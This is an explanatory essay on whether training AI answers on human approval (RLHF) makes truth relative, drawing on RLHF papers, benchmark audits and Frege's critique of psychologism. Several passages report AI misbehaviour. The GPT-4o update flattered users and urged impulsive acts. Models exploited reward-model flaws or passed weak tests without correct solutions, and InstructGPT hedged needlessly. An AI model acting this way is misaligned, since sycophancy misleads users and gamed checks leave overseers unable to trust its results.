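# Does defining correct AI answers by human approval make truth relative?

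## How human judgement comes to decide which AI answers count as correct

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. This training makes it fluent, but it may still make up facts, or carry on in the style of a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this later training relies on human judgement. They hire raters to judge or compare the model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters favoured. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

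If an answer is correct because raters approve it, and raters disagree, then truth seems to depend on which raters the developer happened to hire. Whether that follows depends on what "correct" means at each step of the argument and on how the training procedure uses a rater's choice.

### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, and later work has mostly followed its outline. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each showing which answer was ranked higher. These records are called preference data.

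The developer next fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The developer adjusts it until the answer that raters chose tends to score higher than the one they passed over. In the last step, the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the language model. The language model answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because optimising hard for the score tends to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Raters label nothing in this step, so their judgement affects it only through the reward model's scores.

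Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer, which was accurate. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office, or may have just thought the longer, more careful reply looked better. The record holds only the choice, so the fitting procedure treats both cases alike.

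What connects choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives it in a few lines. Give each answer a positive strength p, and suppose that the chance of a rater picking A over B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A/(p_A + p_B). A network can output any number, negative ones included, so write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives:

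P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of them, so preference data cannot establish a score above which an answer counts as good, let alone true. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

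### The wet street

Consider a question with a textbook answer: "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained. Is this valid?"

An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. This one is invalid because a burst pipe can wet the street on a dry day, in which case both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. It is tempting because rain is the usual cause of wet streets, so "it rained" is often a sensible guess.

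Suppose a developer shows a panel of raters two answers, "valid" and "not valid", and 70% prefer "valid". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score for "valid" exceeds the score for "not valid" by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developer instead hires a panel of logicians, and only 10% prefer "valid", the gap becomes ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The two reward models rank the answers in opposite orders, but neither contains a statistical mistake, because each exactly reproduces its own panel's choices.

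Training can then exaggerate the split. Liu and colleagues write the training objective as the expected score minus τ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. With only two possible answers, the model that maximises this objective has odds of answering "valid" equal to its starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/τ). If the starting odds are even and τ is 0.1, the first panel's majority of seven to three becomes odds of roughly 4,800 to 1 in favour of "valid", and the logicians' nine to one becomes about 3.5 billion to 1 against. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. A user of the first system would almost always get the answer "valid", even though the panel was divided.

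Pooling the raters does not remove the developer's choice. If both panels' choices go into one dataset, "valid" comes out ahead when more than two thirds of those choices come from the first panel.

### Mechanical checks and AI judges

Human raters no longer supply all of the training signal. Developers now use verifiable rewards, especially in mathematics and programming, where a mechanical check produces the training score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes replacing the reward model with a function that compares the response with a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists areas where verifiable rewards work, including symbolic mathematics, code that has to pass tests, formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games.

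In *Lecture 8*, Lambert separates the two methods by subject. Mathematics has right answers, and preferences are for questions that have none, such as which of two poems about a goldfish is better. Practice does not quite follow this division. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters take truthfulness into account, and the question about South Africa's president is factual. If raters decided only matters of taste, the worry about truth would be much smaller.

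A program could check the wet-street question mechanically. With P standing for "it rained" and Q for "the street is wet", it would try all four combinations of true and false. When P is false and Q is true, both premises hold and the conclusion fails, so the answer "valid" earns no reward, whatever any panel prefers. Human judgement then goes into designing the check instead of grading each answer. Somebody has to choose the system of logic and decide how to translate "if", which people in conversation often use to mean "if and only if". On that reading the argument *is* valid. Somebody also has to write the tests for a coding problem, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* concedes that a solution can pass verification without being correct, for instance by exploiting a weak test.

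An AI judge is a language model that does the rater's job. In the simplest arrangement, which Lambert's *Lecture 2* illustrates, the developer instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to pick the better answer or declare a tie. A more elaborate arrangement, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a rubric. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the marks combine into a score between 0 and 1. The paper calls that score a proxy, and *Autorubric* (2026) likewise notes that rubric scores are interpretable but, unlike the results of a programmed check, cannot be verified deterministically.

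People still shape these judgements indirectly. Experts had curated the criteria for the prompts in *Autorubric*'s training experiment, about seven per prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, but it worked from reference answers already in the datasets. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that when a model judges answers against a written list of principles, people chose those principles, and the model learned from human writing what the words in them cover.

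### Relativism, mind-dependence and psychologism

Baghramian and Carter (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe relativism roughly as the view that truth and falsity, right and wrong, and standards of reasoning are products of differing conventions and frameworks, and have no authority outside the context that produced them. Of the many positions this covers, the one at issue here is relativism about truth, which holds that the same claim can be true for one person or group and false for another, with neither mistaken. On this view, people who disagree "may all be correct" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017).

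In the wet street example, a relativist has to hold that the same argument, with "if" meaning the same thing, is valid for the first panel and not valid for the logicians. This is a stronger view than the view that people believe different things. It is also stronger than the view that "it is raining" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo, because those two speakers are making different claims about different places.

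Mind-dependence is easy to confuse with relativism. A truth is mind-dependent when it holds because of what people think or feel. A banknote is worth ten euros because people treat it as worth ten euros, but its value doesn't change from one customer to the next, and someone who takes it for a twenty is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* helps explain the confusion. It describes relativists as typically denying at least one of several things, namely that truths hold for all times and frameworks, that they are objective, and that competing claims exclude one another. Someone who denies only objectivity has accepted mind-dependence but may still hold that there is one right answer for everybody.

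Psychologism, which is narrower than either, is the view that the laws of logic are, or rest on, facts about how people think. Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl, writing around 1900, made the classic case against it. If psychologism is right, evidence about human reasoning bears on whether the wet-street argument is valid in a way it otherwise could not. Even then, a majority vote might not settle whether the argument is valid, because the relevant facts might be about how people reason on careful reflection and not which answer they pick in half a minute.

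### What approval might be

There are at least three views of what a rater's approval does. On the definitional reading, approval makes an answer correct. On the evidential reading, approval is fallible evidence that an answer is correct, as a thermometer reading is fallible evidence of a fever. On the authority reading, approval settles what a system should say, without settling what is true. (Coyne's own classification includes evidence and authority, and adds the role of extending the developer's judgement to new cases.)

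*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) defends, or comes close to defending, the definitional reading. It starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that words get their meaning from their role in inference. It holds that the correctness of what a conversational model says is grounded in raters' preference feedback and the reward model fitted to it, and it recommends a consensus theory of truth, on which a community of speakers determines what is true. It argues that a text-only model has no senses, so its only contact with the world is through the people who supply its text, ratings and conversations. If every "Apples are red" in the training text became "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably come to say that apples are rainbow-coloured.

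It probably would. But that shows that people control what the model says about apples, which the other side can accept, and the colour of apples would not change. According to the paper, people can easily distort the truths that reach a model this way. It is hard to see what they would be distorting if their input settled the truth. A consensus theorist can reply that people distort the truth when they depart from what the wider community of speakers accepts. That reply is coherent, but it already implies that the raters do not have the final say on what is true.

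### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the worry becomes an argument. "Just in case" has its philosophical sense of "if and only if".

1. An answer is correct just in case raters approve it.
2. A factual answer is correct just in case it is true.
3. So a factual answer is true just in case raters approve it.
4. Groups of raters approve incompatible answers, and no group is privileged.
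5. So truth varies with the group.

If "correct" means the same thing in (1) and (2), then (3) follows, but the two premises are plausible under different meanings. In (2), "correct" means true. In talk about training, a correct answer is often just one that is rewarded with a high score, and in that sense (1) is a fair rough description of RLHF. It is only rough because the reward model also scores answers that no rater saw. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, also treat the reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values.

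Philosophers have noticed that the meaning of "correct" can vary. *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account* (2017) reports Thomson's view that correctness depends on the kind of thing being judged, and Engel's proposal that for beliefs it is truth. If "correct" means "rewarded" in the first premise and "true" in the second, then the first becomes "an answer is rewarded if and only if raters approve it" and the second becomes "a factual answer is true if and only if it is true", and nothing follows about how truth relates to approval.

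This does not refute the definitional reading. Its defender can assert (1) with "correct" meaning "true", and (3) then follows. But (1) is then the claim in dispute, and a description of how RLHF works is no longer an argument for it.

Even (3) is weaker than the definitional reading, which holds that answers are true because people approve them. "If and only if" means that truth and approval always occur together, not that one produces the other. A panel that never made a logical mistake would approve exactly the right answers about validity, and someone who holds the evidential reading could accept (3) for that panel.

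The step from (4) to (5) also depends on an unstated decision. If we apply (3) to the wet-street argument without specifying whose approval counts, the argument is valid because the first panel approves "valid", and not valid because the logicians approve "not valid". This is a contradiction. Relativism follows only if we rewrite (3) to say that an answer is true *for a group* just in case that group approves it. A critic will take the contradiction as a reason to give up (1). A relativist will answer that (1) meant the rewritten version all along, though then the dissenting 30% of the first panel would seem to be a group too, with its own truth. Anyone who thinks the judgement of suitable people settles the question will reject the second half of (4), and so accept mind-dependence without relativism.

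Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different steps. Developers' documents and conduct show whether (1) describes what they do. A developer who overrules raters on a point of fact, for example, is not treating their approval as final. Whether (1) holds when "correct" means true is a philosophical question, and so is whether any group is privileged. Studies of raters can establish the first half of (4), but only if the groups were answering the same question. The two readings of "if" show how easily groups might answer different ones. Mathematical results can show whether ratings alone could ever reveal which of two disagreeing panels is right, which matters most to the evidential reading.

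Training experiments bear on (3), because if approval rises while accuracy falls, the two do not go together. To find that out, experimenters need a measure of truth that does not consist of the approval they are testing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that testing a model with the same pool of raters who trained it shows only that it has fitted those raters, not that their judgements capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues measured helpfulness mainly by raters' preferences, but measured truthfulness with a separate set of questions and a count of made-up information. A defender of the definitional reading can still object that these truthfulness measures merely record the approval of other people, those who wrote the answer key or did the counting. More experiments of the same kind will not answer that objection, since people design the measures in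 those too.

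## What developers say ratings stand for, and what they do when ratings prove wrong

Developers discard some of their raters' verdicts. If step (1) described how developers work, they would have no grounds for doing this, because a rater could never be wrong about an answer. Their grounds depend on what they hired the raters to do, which their papers often leave unclear.

### Three jobs a rater might have

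Coyne separates three such jobs, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

When ratings serve as an extension of the designers' judgment, raters stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every answer themselves. Raters try to answer as the designers would, and if the designers think a rating is wrong, they have no reason to keep it. When ratings serve as evidence, raters know or notice something the designers don't, so it would be irrational for the designers to ignore them. Their evidence might be about a plain fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, or about a community, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive.

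When ratings are treated as authority, the verdict counts because of who the raters are. It gives the developer a reason to act but no reason to believe anything. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater could have this authority. A randomly chosen panel that represents the public might have it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if the developer has agreed to be bound by the panel's verdicts.

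Suppose again that 70% of a panel approves the answer "valid" to the wet-street question. A developer who wanted the panel to extend her own judgement, and who knows some logic, discards the vote. If she wanted the vote as evidence of the correct answer, she asks whether anyone on the panel has studied logic. If she gave the panel authority, she has to let the system answer "valid", but she can still think the argument is invalid.

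Coyne also works out what each job implies for running the process:

| What raters supply | Whom to hire | How to check them | How to combine their verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with one another | Take the majority and treat dissent as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Compare them with one another | Usually take the majority |
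| Evidence about what a community thinks | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement, with the designers or with one another | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Don't expect agreement here either | Ask what is fair; majority rule is a common starting point |

The advice to take a majority on factual questions draws on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time on a panel of three and about 75% on a panel of eleven. If each rater's chance is below 50%, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. Only 30% of the first wet-street panel chose the right answer. At that rate, a majority of three is right about 22% of the time and a majority of eleven about 8%. A developer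 who treats ratings as evidence therefore needs to know roughly how often raters get that kind of question right before she hires more of them.

For factual accuracy, Coyne recommends treating ratings as evidence, since the designers of a language model have no special insight into, say, medication. For political controversies, he recommends treating ratings as authoritative. One of his examples is whether a system should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether the system states it.

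One of his categories comes close to the definitional reading. He argues that whether an expression is offensive depends on what some community believes or values, so the community's view determines the correct answer. But the raters only report that view, and an unrepresentative panel can report it wrongly.

### What the founding papers asked of raters

The papers that established RLHF for language models date from 2020 to 2022. Practice has changed since, but the papers record what developers originally wanted from raters.

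In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Coyne classes this as extension. In an earlier project, raters had approved summaries that the researchers running it considered fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often raters agreed with them. They were surprised that raters preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the dataset's reference summaries, but when they checked by hand, they mostly agreed with the raters.

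This paper comes closest of the founding papers to defining quality by approval, but the approval that counts is the researchers' own. They also based their judgement on something specific, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. Raters scored accuracy separately, by how much of what the summary states is in the post. A summary can be perfectly accurate in that sense and still be false if the person who wrote the post was lying.

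Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and so indirectly to OpenAI's. When they selected raters, they used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels, both for flagging sensitive text and for comparing answers. But they said they were not claiming that they, their raters or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

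Their instructions on truth are harder to reconcile with step (1). While collecting training data, they told raters to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". A rater who followed the training instructions could therefore choose the less truthful of two answers because it was more helpful, and the reward model learned from that choice even though it wasn't a judgment about which answer was true. Even in the final evaluation, raters could prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one if the stakes were low.

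The final instructions also explained what "truthful" meant. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer says she didn't, and an answer that calls the matter unclear is misleading. A rater who prefers the unclear answer has therefore made a mistake by the researchers' standard.

Ouyang and colleagues went further and blamed some of InstructGPT's faults partly on what raters had rewarded. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers listed this among its "simple mistakes", since the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model had picked up the preference. If approval made answers correct, the kind of hedging that raters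 approved would not have been a mistake.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave raters much more freedom. They wrote that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret" the concepts "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They did not select raters for agreement, and they hoped to draw on the wisdom of the crowd by collecting a large and varied body of ratings. Coyne counts this as treating ratings as evidence, and the appeal to the crowd's wisdom supports him. But people who may decide what "harmless" means are doing more than reporting on harm, so that part of the policy fits about as well with treating ratings as authority.

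Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, criticise the policy as a refusal to say what acceptable behaviour is. They contrast it with an earlier warning, from the people who proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" as goals, that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how they define its alignment. They also cite experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical, which is a criticism only if the raters could be wrong.

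The raters' freedom also had limits. Bai and colleagues banned a few raters for very poor work, which required some standard of good work other than the rater's own choices. Letting raters decide what counts as helpful is also very different from letting them decide facts, such as who won an election.

DeepMind has separated approval from truth most explicitly. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and show raters a passage in support of its answer. They asked raters whether the answer was plausible, meaning that it could be true, and whether the passage supported it. Raters judged 78% of the factual answers that came with evidence to be both plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that such answers "are not necessarily factually correct", because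 raters had checked only the passage they were shown.

To get a rough measure of correctness, some of the researchers checked 200 conversations, half with Sparrow and half with a simpler model that did not search. They ignored the evidence Sparrow had supplied, looked claims up in outside sources and rated answers on a scale from false to true. They judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. This is close to the raters' 78%, but the two figures measure different things, and the researchers' figure covers only the questions people happened to ask. Glaese and colleagues warned that anyone trying to get Sparrow to make mistakes could easily do so.

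They also defined a "correct" statement, roughly, as one in which common sense or a trustworthy source supports each factual claim, and they conceded that this "rules out some true statements". A true claim that no source supports would be an example. "Correct" is therefore a practical label that people can apply, and it differs in meaning from "true". Steps (1) and (2) of the argument depend on the ambiguity between these two senses of "correct".

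Sparrow's raters sometimes revised their first judgments. Before seeing an answer, they said whether it would need evidence from the web. In about half the cases where they had asked for evidence and Sparrow gave none, they decided after seeing the answer that evidence would not have helped. Glaese and colleagues attributed some of the remaining cases to mislabelling.

### Rules against pleasing the user

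Developers now publish principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had an entire section against sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the listener wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also lists honesty and transparency among the Spec's principles.

A rule against sycophancy makes sense only if an answer can please the listener and still be bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training signals that check whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Spec, and separately whether users like them. If the definitional reading were right and users were the ones whose approval counted, checking whether a factual answer is correct would be the same as checking whether users approve of it.

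Anthropic's use of written principles began with Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges responses. One instruction, which Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote, tells the judging model to choose the less harmful of two responses and to pick what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. This makes the standard an imagined person of good character instead of the people who happen to be rating. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these virtues can conflict. For example, when someone proudly shows a friend a bad business plan, a friendly reply may differ from a wise one.

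Principles are cheap to write, though, and a company that also trains on users' approval may not live up to them.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

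In training the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI found the signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Most of what OpenAI saw before the release was encouraging. The model did well on standard test sets, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small share of users receive the new version so that the company can compare reactions. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease.

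By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It later called the release "the wrong call". Although the A/B results had not changed, OpenAI had changed its mind about how much weight to give them, and it wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. It also promised to block future releases over such doubts, even when A/B tests look good.

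People treat evidence that way once they have learned to distrust it. The release fits less well with the view that ratings are only evidence, because for a few days users' approval did determine how ChatGPT behaved. A company can say in its published principles that approval is fallible and still treat it as decisive when the numbers are good.

The case is also limited as evidence about truth, because most of the faults that OpenAI described were not false statements. Encouraging someone to quit a job on impulse is bad advice, but it need not involve a factual error. OpenAI came closest to complaining about truth when it called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" in its first statement.

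OpenAI also kept relying on approval. It monitored user feedback, among other signals, over that weekend, and one of its remedies was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who thinks approval defines correctness can say that considered approval corrected hasty approval, as one would expect if the right kind of approval had been the standard all along. A company might also withdraw an embarrassing product to protect its reputation, whatever it believes about truth.

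### Tests that rejected correct solutions

Some disputes about benchmarks, the sets of problems people use to compare models, are plainly about which answers are right. A mechanical check usually produces the score, but the people who wrote the tests or answer key may have made mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that checks models' solutions to programming problems by running tests on them. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark could well be lower. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

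For example, a problem might call for a function that returns the names of all customers, while the test also requires alphabetical order, which the problem doesn't specify. A program that returns all the right names in a different order would fail the test even though it solves the problem as written.

If "correct" meant "passes the tests", it would be a contradiction to say that a test had rejected a correct solution. OpenAI's auditors evidently meant something else by the word. They could compare the test with the problem it was supposed to represent and find that the two did not match.

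In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a revised version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. An error in an answer key can cause a model to lose points for a right answer or gain them for a wrong one. If Epoch had instead defined the right answers as the ones in its key, it would have avoided a lot of work, but the scores would have meant very little.

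Neither correction involved a rater's approval, so they do not test step (1) directly. They matter because a mechanical check is the obvious place to look for a standard that doesn't depend on approval, and the people who run such checks treat their results as fallible too.

### When one verdict replaces another

In all these cases somebody decided that a score, favourable or unfavourable, was wrong. This is easy to explain on the evidential reading, which treats a score as evidence about something else, because evidence can be misleading. Step (1) fails as a description of what developers mean by "correct".

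But people made the correction each time. Stiennon and colleagues trusted their own judgement over their raters', OpenAI eventually sided with its testers, and auditors corrected the people who had written the tests. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion among themselves about whether one of Sparrow's replies was good, in which every step was an improvement but also another human judgement. One researcher objected that the reply assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it did not, and the first conceded. Then a third noticed a different flaw that both had missed.

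Someone who defines correctness by approval can still accept that ratings are sometimes wrong. They can say that the approval of better-placed judges makes an answer correct, and that later judges may be better placed than earlier ones. Any given verdict can turn out wrong, but this does not prove that something other than verdicts makes it wrong. Similarly, a higher court can overturn a lower court's ruling, and people may still disagree about whether the law is anything more than what courts decide.

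The critic's best reply is to point to how the correctors worked. Glaese and colleagues checked whether Sparrow's claims were true by looking them up, not by asking a larger panel which answers it preferred. An auditor who finds a flawed test can point to a mismatch between the test and the problem that existed before anyone noticed it. Further corrections won't settle the matter, though, because the defender can answer as before that people wrote the sources and people decide what counts as a mismatch.

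Relativists can explain these cases too. They can say that the GPT-4o update was good by the standard of the users who liked it and bad by OpenAI's. OpenAI's admission of a mistake also fits their view, because the company had already discouraged sycophancy in the Model Spec and so fell short of its own standard. A wrong answer key is different because Epoch and the people who wrote its problems presumably accepted the same mathematics, so there was no second standard by which the wrong answer was right. Relativists can accept that people make mistakes within a standard they share. Their claim is about groups whose standards differ, so a corrected answer key has no bearing on it.

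## Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true

A developer who overrules her raters on a point of fact assumes that people can approve a false answer. In 1893 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege argued that a claim could be false even if everybody accepted it. He made the argument in the Foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, where he set out to derive arithmetic from a few laws of logic. Some of his contemporaries held that those laws were generalisations about human thinking. If they were right, arithmetic would rest on psychology. Frege spent about ten pages attacking their view, and his translators note that he aimed in particular at the *Logik* that the philosopher Benno Erdmann had published in 1892.

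### Two meanings of "law"

People often call the laws of logic "laws of thought". Frege distrusted the phrase because "law" has two meanings. A law of physics describes what happens, while a moral law prescribes what people should do. Anyone who reads "laws of thought" in the first sense will suppose that logic describes how people think, which would make it a branch of psychology.

Frege agreed that logical laws are descriptions but denied that they describe thinking. One of his examples is the law of identity, that every object is identical with itself. This law is about objects. It also bears on how people should think, because anyone who wants to believe the truth should not believe something that conflicts with it. The same is true of laws in other sciences. If copper conducts electricity, anyone who wants to believe the truth about copper should believe that it does. Logical laws differ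 only in being more general, since they apply to thinking about any subject.

Frege's objection to psychologism rests on a difference between two kinds of descriptive law. Psychological laws describe the conditions under which people take things to be true, whereas logical laws describe what is true. Readers often reduce this to the gap between "is" and "ought", with psychology describing how people do think and logic prescribing how they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), that is a misreading. It is understandable, since Frege does write that logical laws prescribe how to think. But he doesn't object to deriving an "ought" from an "is", because he thinks every descriptive law yields a prescription.

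Frege illustrates the difference by stating the law of identity in two ways. The first is that people in 1893 find it impossible to accept that an object differs from itself, and the second is that every object is identical with itself. Only the first mentions people and a date. Frege holds that neither follows from the other, since people might be unable to doubt something false and might easily doubt something true.

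Richard Kroner reversed Frege's order, in which logic describes before it prescribes. Writing in 1909, he thought that the highest law of logic was a command that every reasoner ought to think what is true, and that descriptions of good reasoning depend on this command. His view doesn't support defining correct answers by human approval, because thinking what is true is different from thinking what other people approve.

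### Following a habit and judging it

Psychological laws can also yield prescriptions. Frege compares them to descriptions of healthy digestion, grammatical speech and fashionable dress, which a person can use to stay in line with the average. But fashions differ between countries and change over time, so a rule for dressing fashionably holds only for a particular place and time. Frege thinks a logic drawn from people's habits of thought would have the same limitation.

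A rule drawn from people's habits of inference also cannot show that those habits are bad. If most people infer rain from a wet street, the rule is to infer rain from a wet street. Criticising that inference requires a standard other than what people usually infer.

Constant (2003), in *Frege’s Anti-Psychologism and the Problem of the Objectivity of Knowledge*, counts grounding logic in a community's practices as psychologism, along with grounding it in the wiring of the brain. By that broad definition, grounding the correct answer to a logical question in a rating panel's verdicts is a small-scale case of what Frege objected to.

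### Erdmann's consensus

Erdmann had applied the idea to truth itself. According to Frege, Erdmann equated truth with general validity, based general validity on everyone's being certain of the matter, and based that certainty on agreement among those who judge. Frege replied that this reduces truth to what individuals take to be true. In the translation that Constant uses, Frege insists that "being true is quite different from being held as true", whether by one person, many or all. He adds that there is no contradiction in something being true that everyone takes to be false.

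Frege gives the example that he is writing in his room on 13 July 1893 while the wind howls outside. If this is true, it will stay true even if everyone later believes otherwise. If a historian in 1950 had persuaded the whole world that the day was calm, people would have shared a false belief about the weather in Jena. Frege calls the laws of logic "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which thought can overflow but cannot move.

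Erdmann required general agreement, so a seven-to-three vote by a panel of raters would not settle what is true even on his account. Frege's objection applies both to a majority vote and to general agreement, since he would not accept that even a unanimous vote makes something true.

A defender of psychologism might reply that people never really think illogically. In Constant's example of this reply, if we found "1 + 1 = 3" in a notebook, we would be more inclined to think that a child hadn't yet learned the symbols, or that a mathematician was using them unusually, than that someone who understood them believed it. The laws of logic would then describe human thinking as reliably as the law of gravity describes falling bodies, and the comparison with fashion would be unfair. The 70% who approved "valid" would have read "if" as "if and only if" and then reasoned correctly.

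Some of them may have misunderstood the question. But Constant points out that the defender then has to explain in psychological terms what separates understanding from misunderstanding, which looks no easier than explaining truth. The reply also doesn't help defend a definition by approval, because if the raters who approved "valid" had misunderstood the question, their approval cannot have determined the right answer to it.

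### What a reward model predicts

Frege's argument applies quite directly to machines that learn from votes. A reward model fitted to the first wet-street panel predicts that a rater will choose "valid" over "not valid" about 70% of the time. Written out in full, as Frege wrote out the law of identity, this prediction is about certain people working in a certain month under certain instructions, whereas the statement that the wet-street argument is valid is not about raters. The prediction is at most a small law of taking-to-be-true, since raters also choose answers for other reasons.

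Training turns the prediction into a prescription, because it makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly. The developer can use the score to check whether a new answer fits the panel's habits, but not whether those habits lead to correct answers. If she uses the reward model to check whether the 70% were right, it will give "valid" the higher score because the 70% chose that answer.

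Now add the definitional reading. If the majority's verdict counts as the panel's approval, then it is a contradiction to say that the majority approved "valid" and was mistaken. The other 30% can be mistaken, but only by being outvoted. Yet a burst pipe can wet a street on a dry day, whatever the panel thinks. A defender of the definition has to deny this or say that the panel uses "valid" in a new sense. Denying it is absurd. If the panel uses the word in a new sense, its vote settles nothing about validity in the old one. (The defender can also say that the argument is valid *for the panel*, which is relativism.)

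The argument doesn't count against the evidential reading, which needs Frege's distinction. A rating can be evidence that an answer is true only if the rating and the answer's truth are different things. For example, Frege wrote in the Foreword to his own book that nobody would succeed in showing that his principles led to plainly false conclusions, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. The conviction of a very careful logician had been good evidence for the principles, but it was misleading.

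The authority reading is also compatible with Frege's view. Frege holds that anyone who accepts a law of truth also accepts a rule for judging that applies to everyone at all times. But judging means taking something to be true, and a developer can let a panel decide what a program says without taking its output to be true.

### Truths that nobody has thought of

Frege makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that agreement does not make a thing true, and the second is that there are truths whether or not anybody ever thinks of them. He compares knowing to taking hold of a pencil. The nerves and muscles of the hand are active, but they don't produce the pencil, which was already there. In a later essay he places thoughts, by which he means the things that are true or false, in a "third realm" that is neither physical nor mental. Constant remarks that most philosophers have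 been reluctant to accept such a realm.

Christoph Sigwart and Moritz Schlick rejected this second claim. They were answering Husserl, who also held it, but their reply works equally well against Frege. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sigwart holds that only assertions and opinions can be true or false, and that somebody has to make or hold them. He says that the planets followed the law of gravity long before Newton, but that human knowledge contained no true sentence about it until Newton formulated one. After that, the sentence was true of the past as well. Schlick agreed in 1910 that no judgement is true apart from somebody's act of judging, but added that the facts that true judgements are based on do not depend on us.

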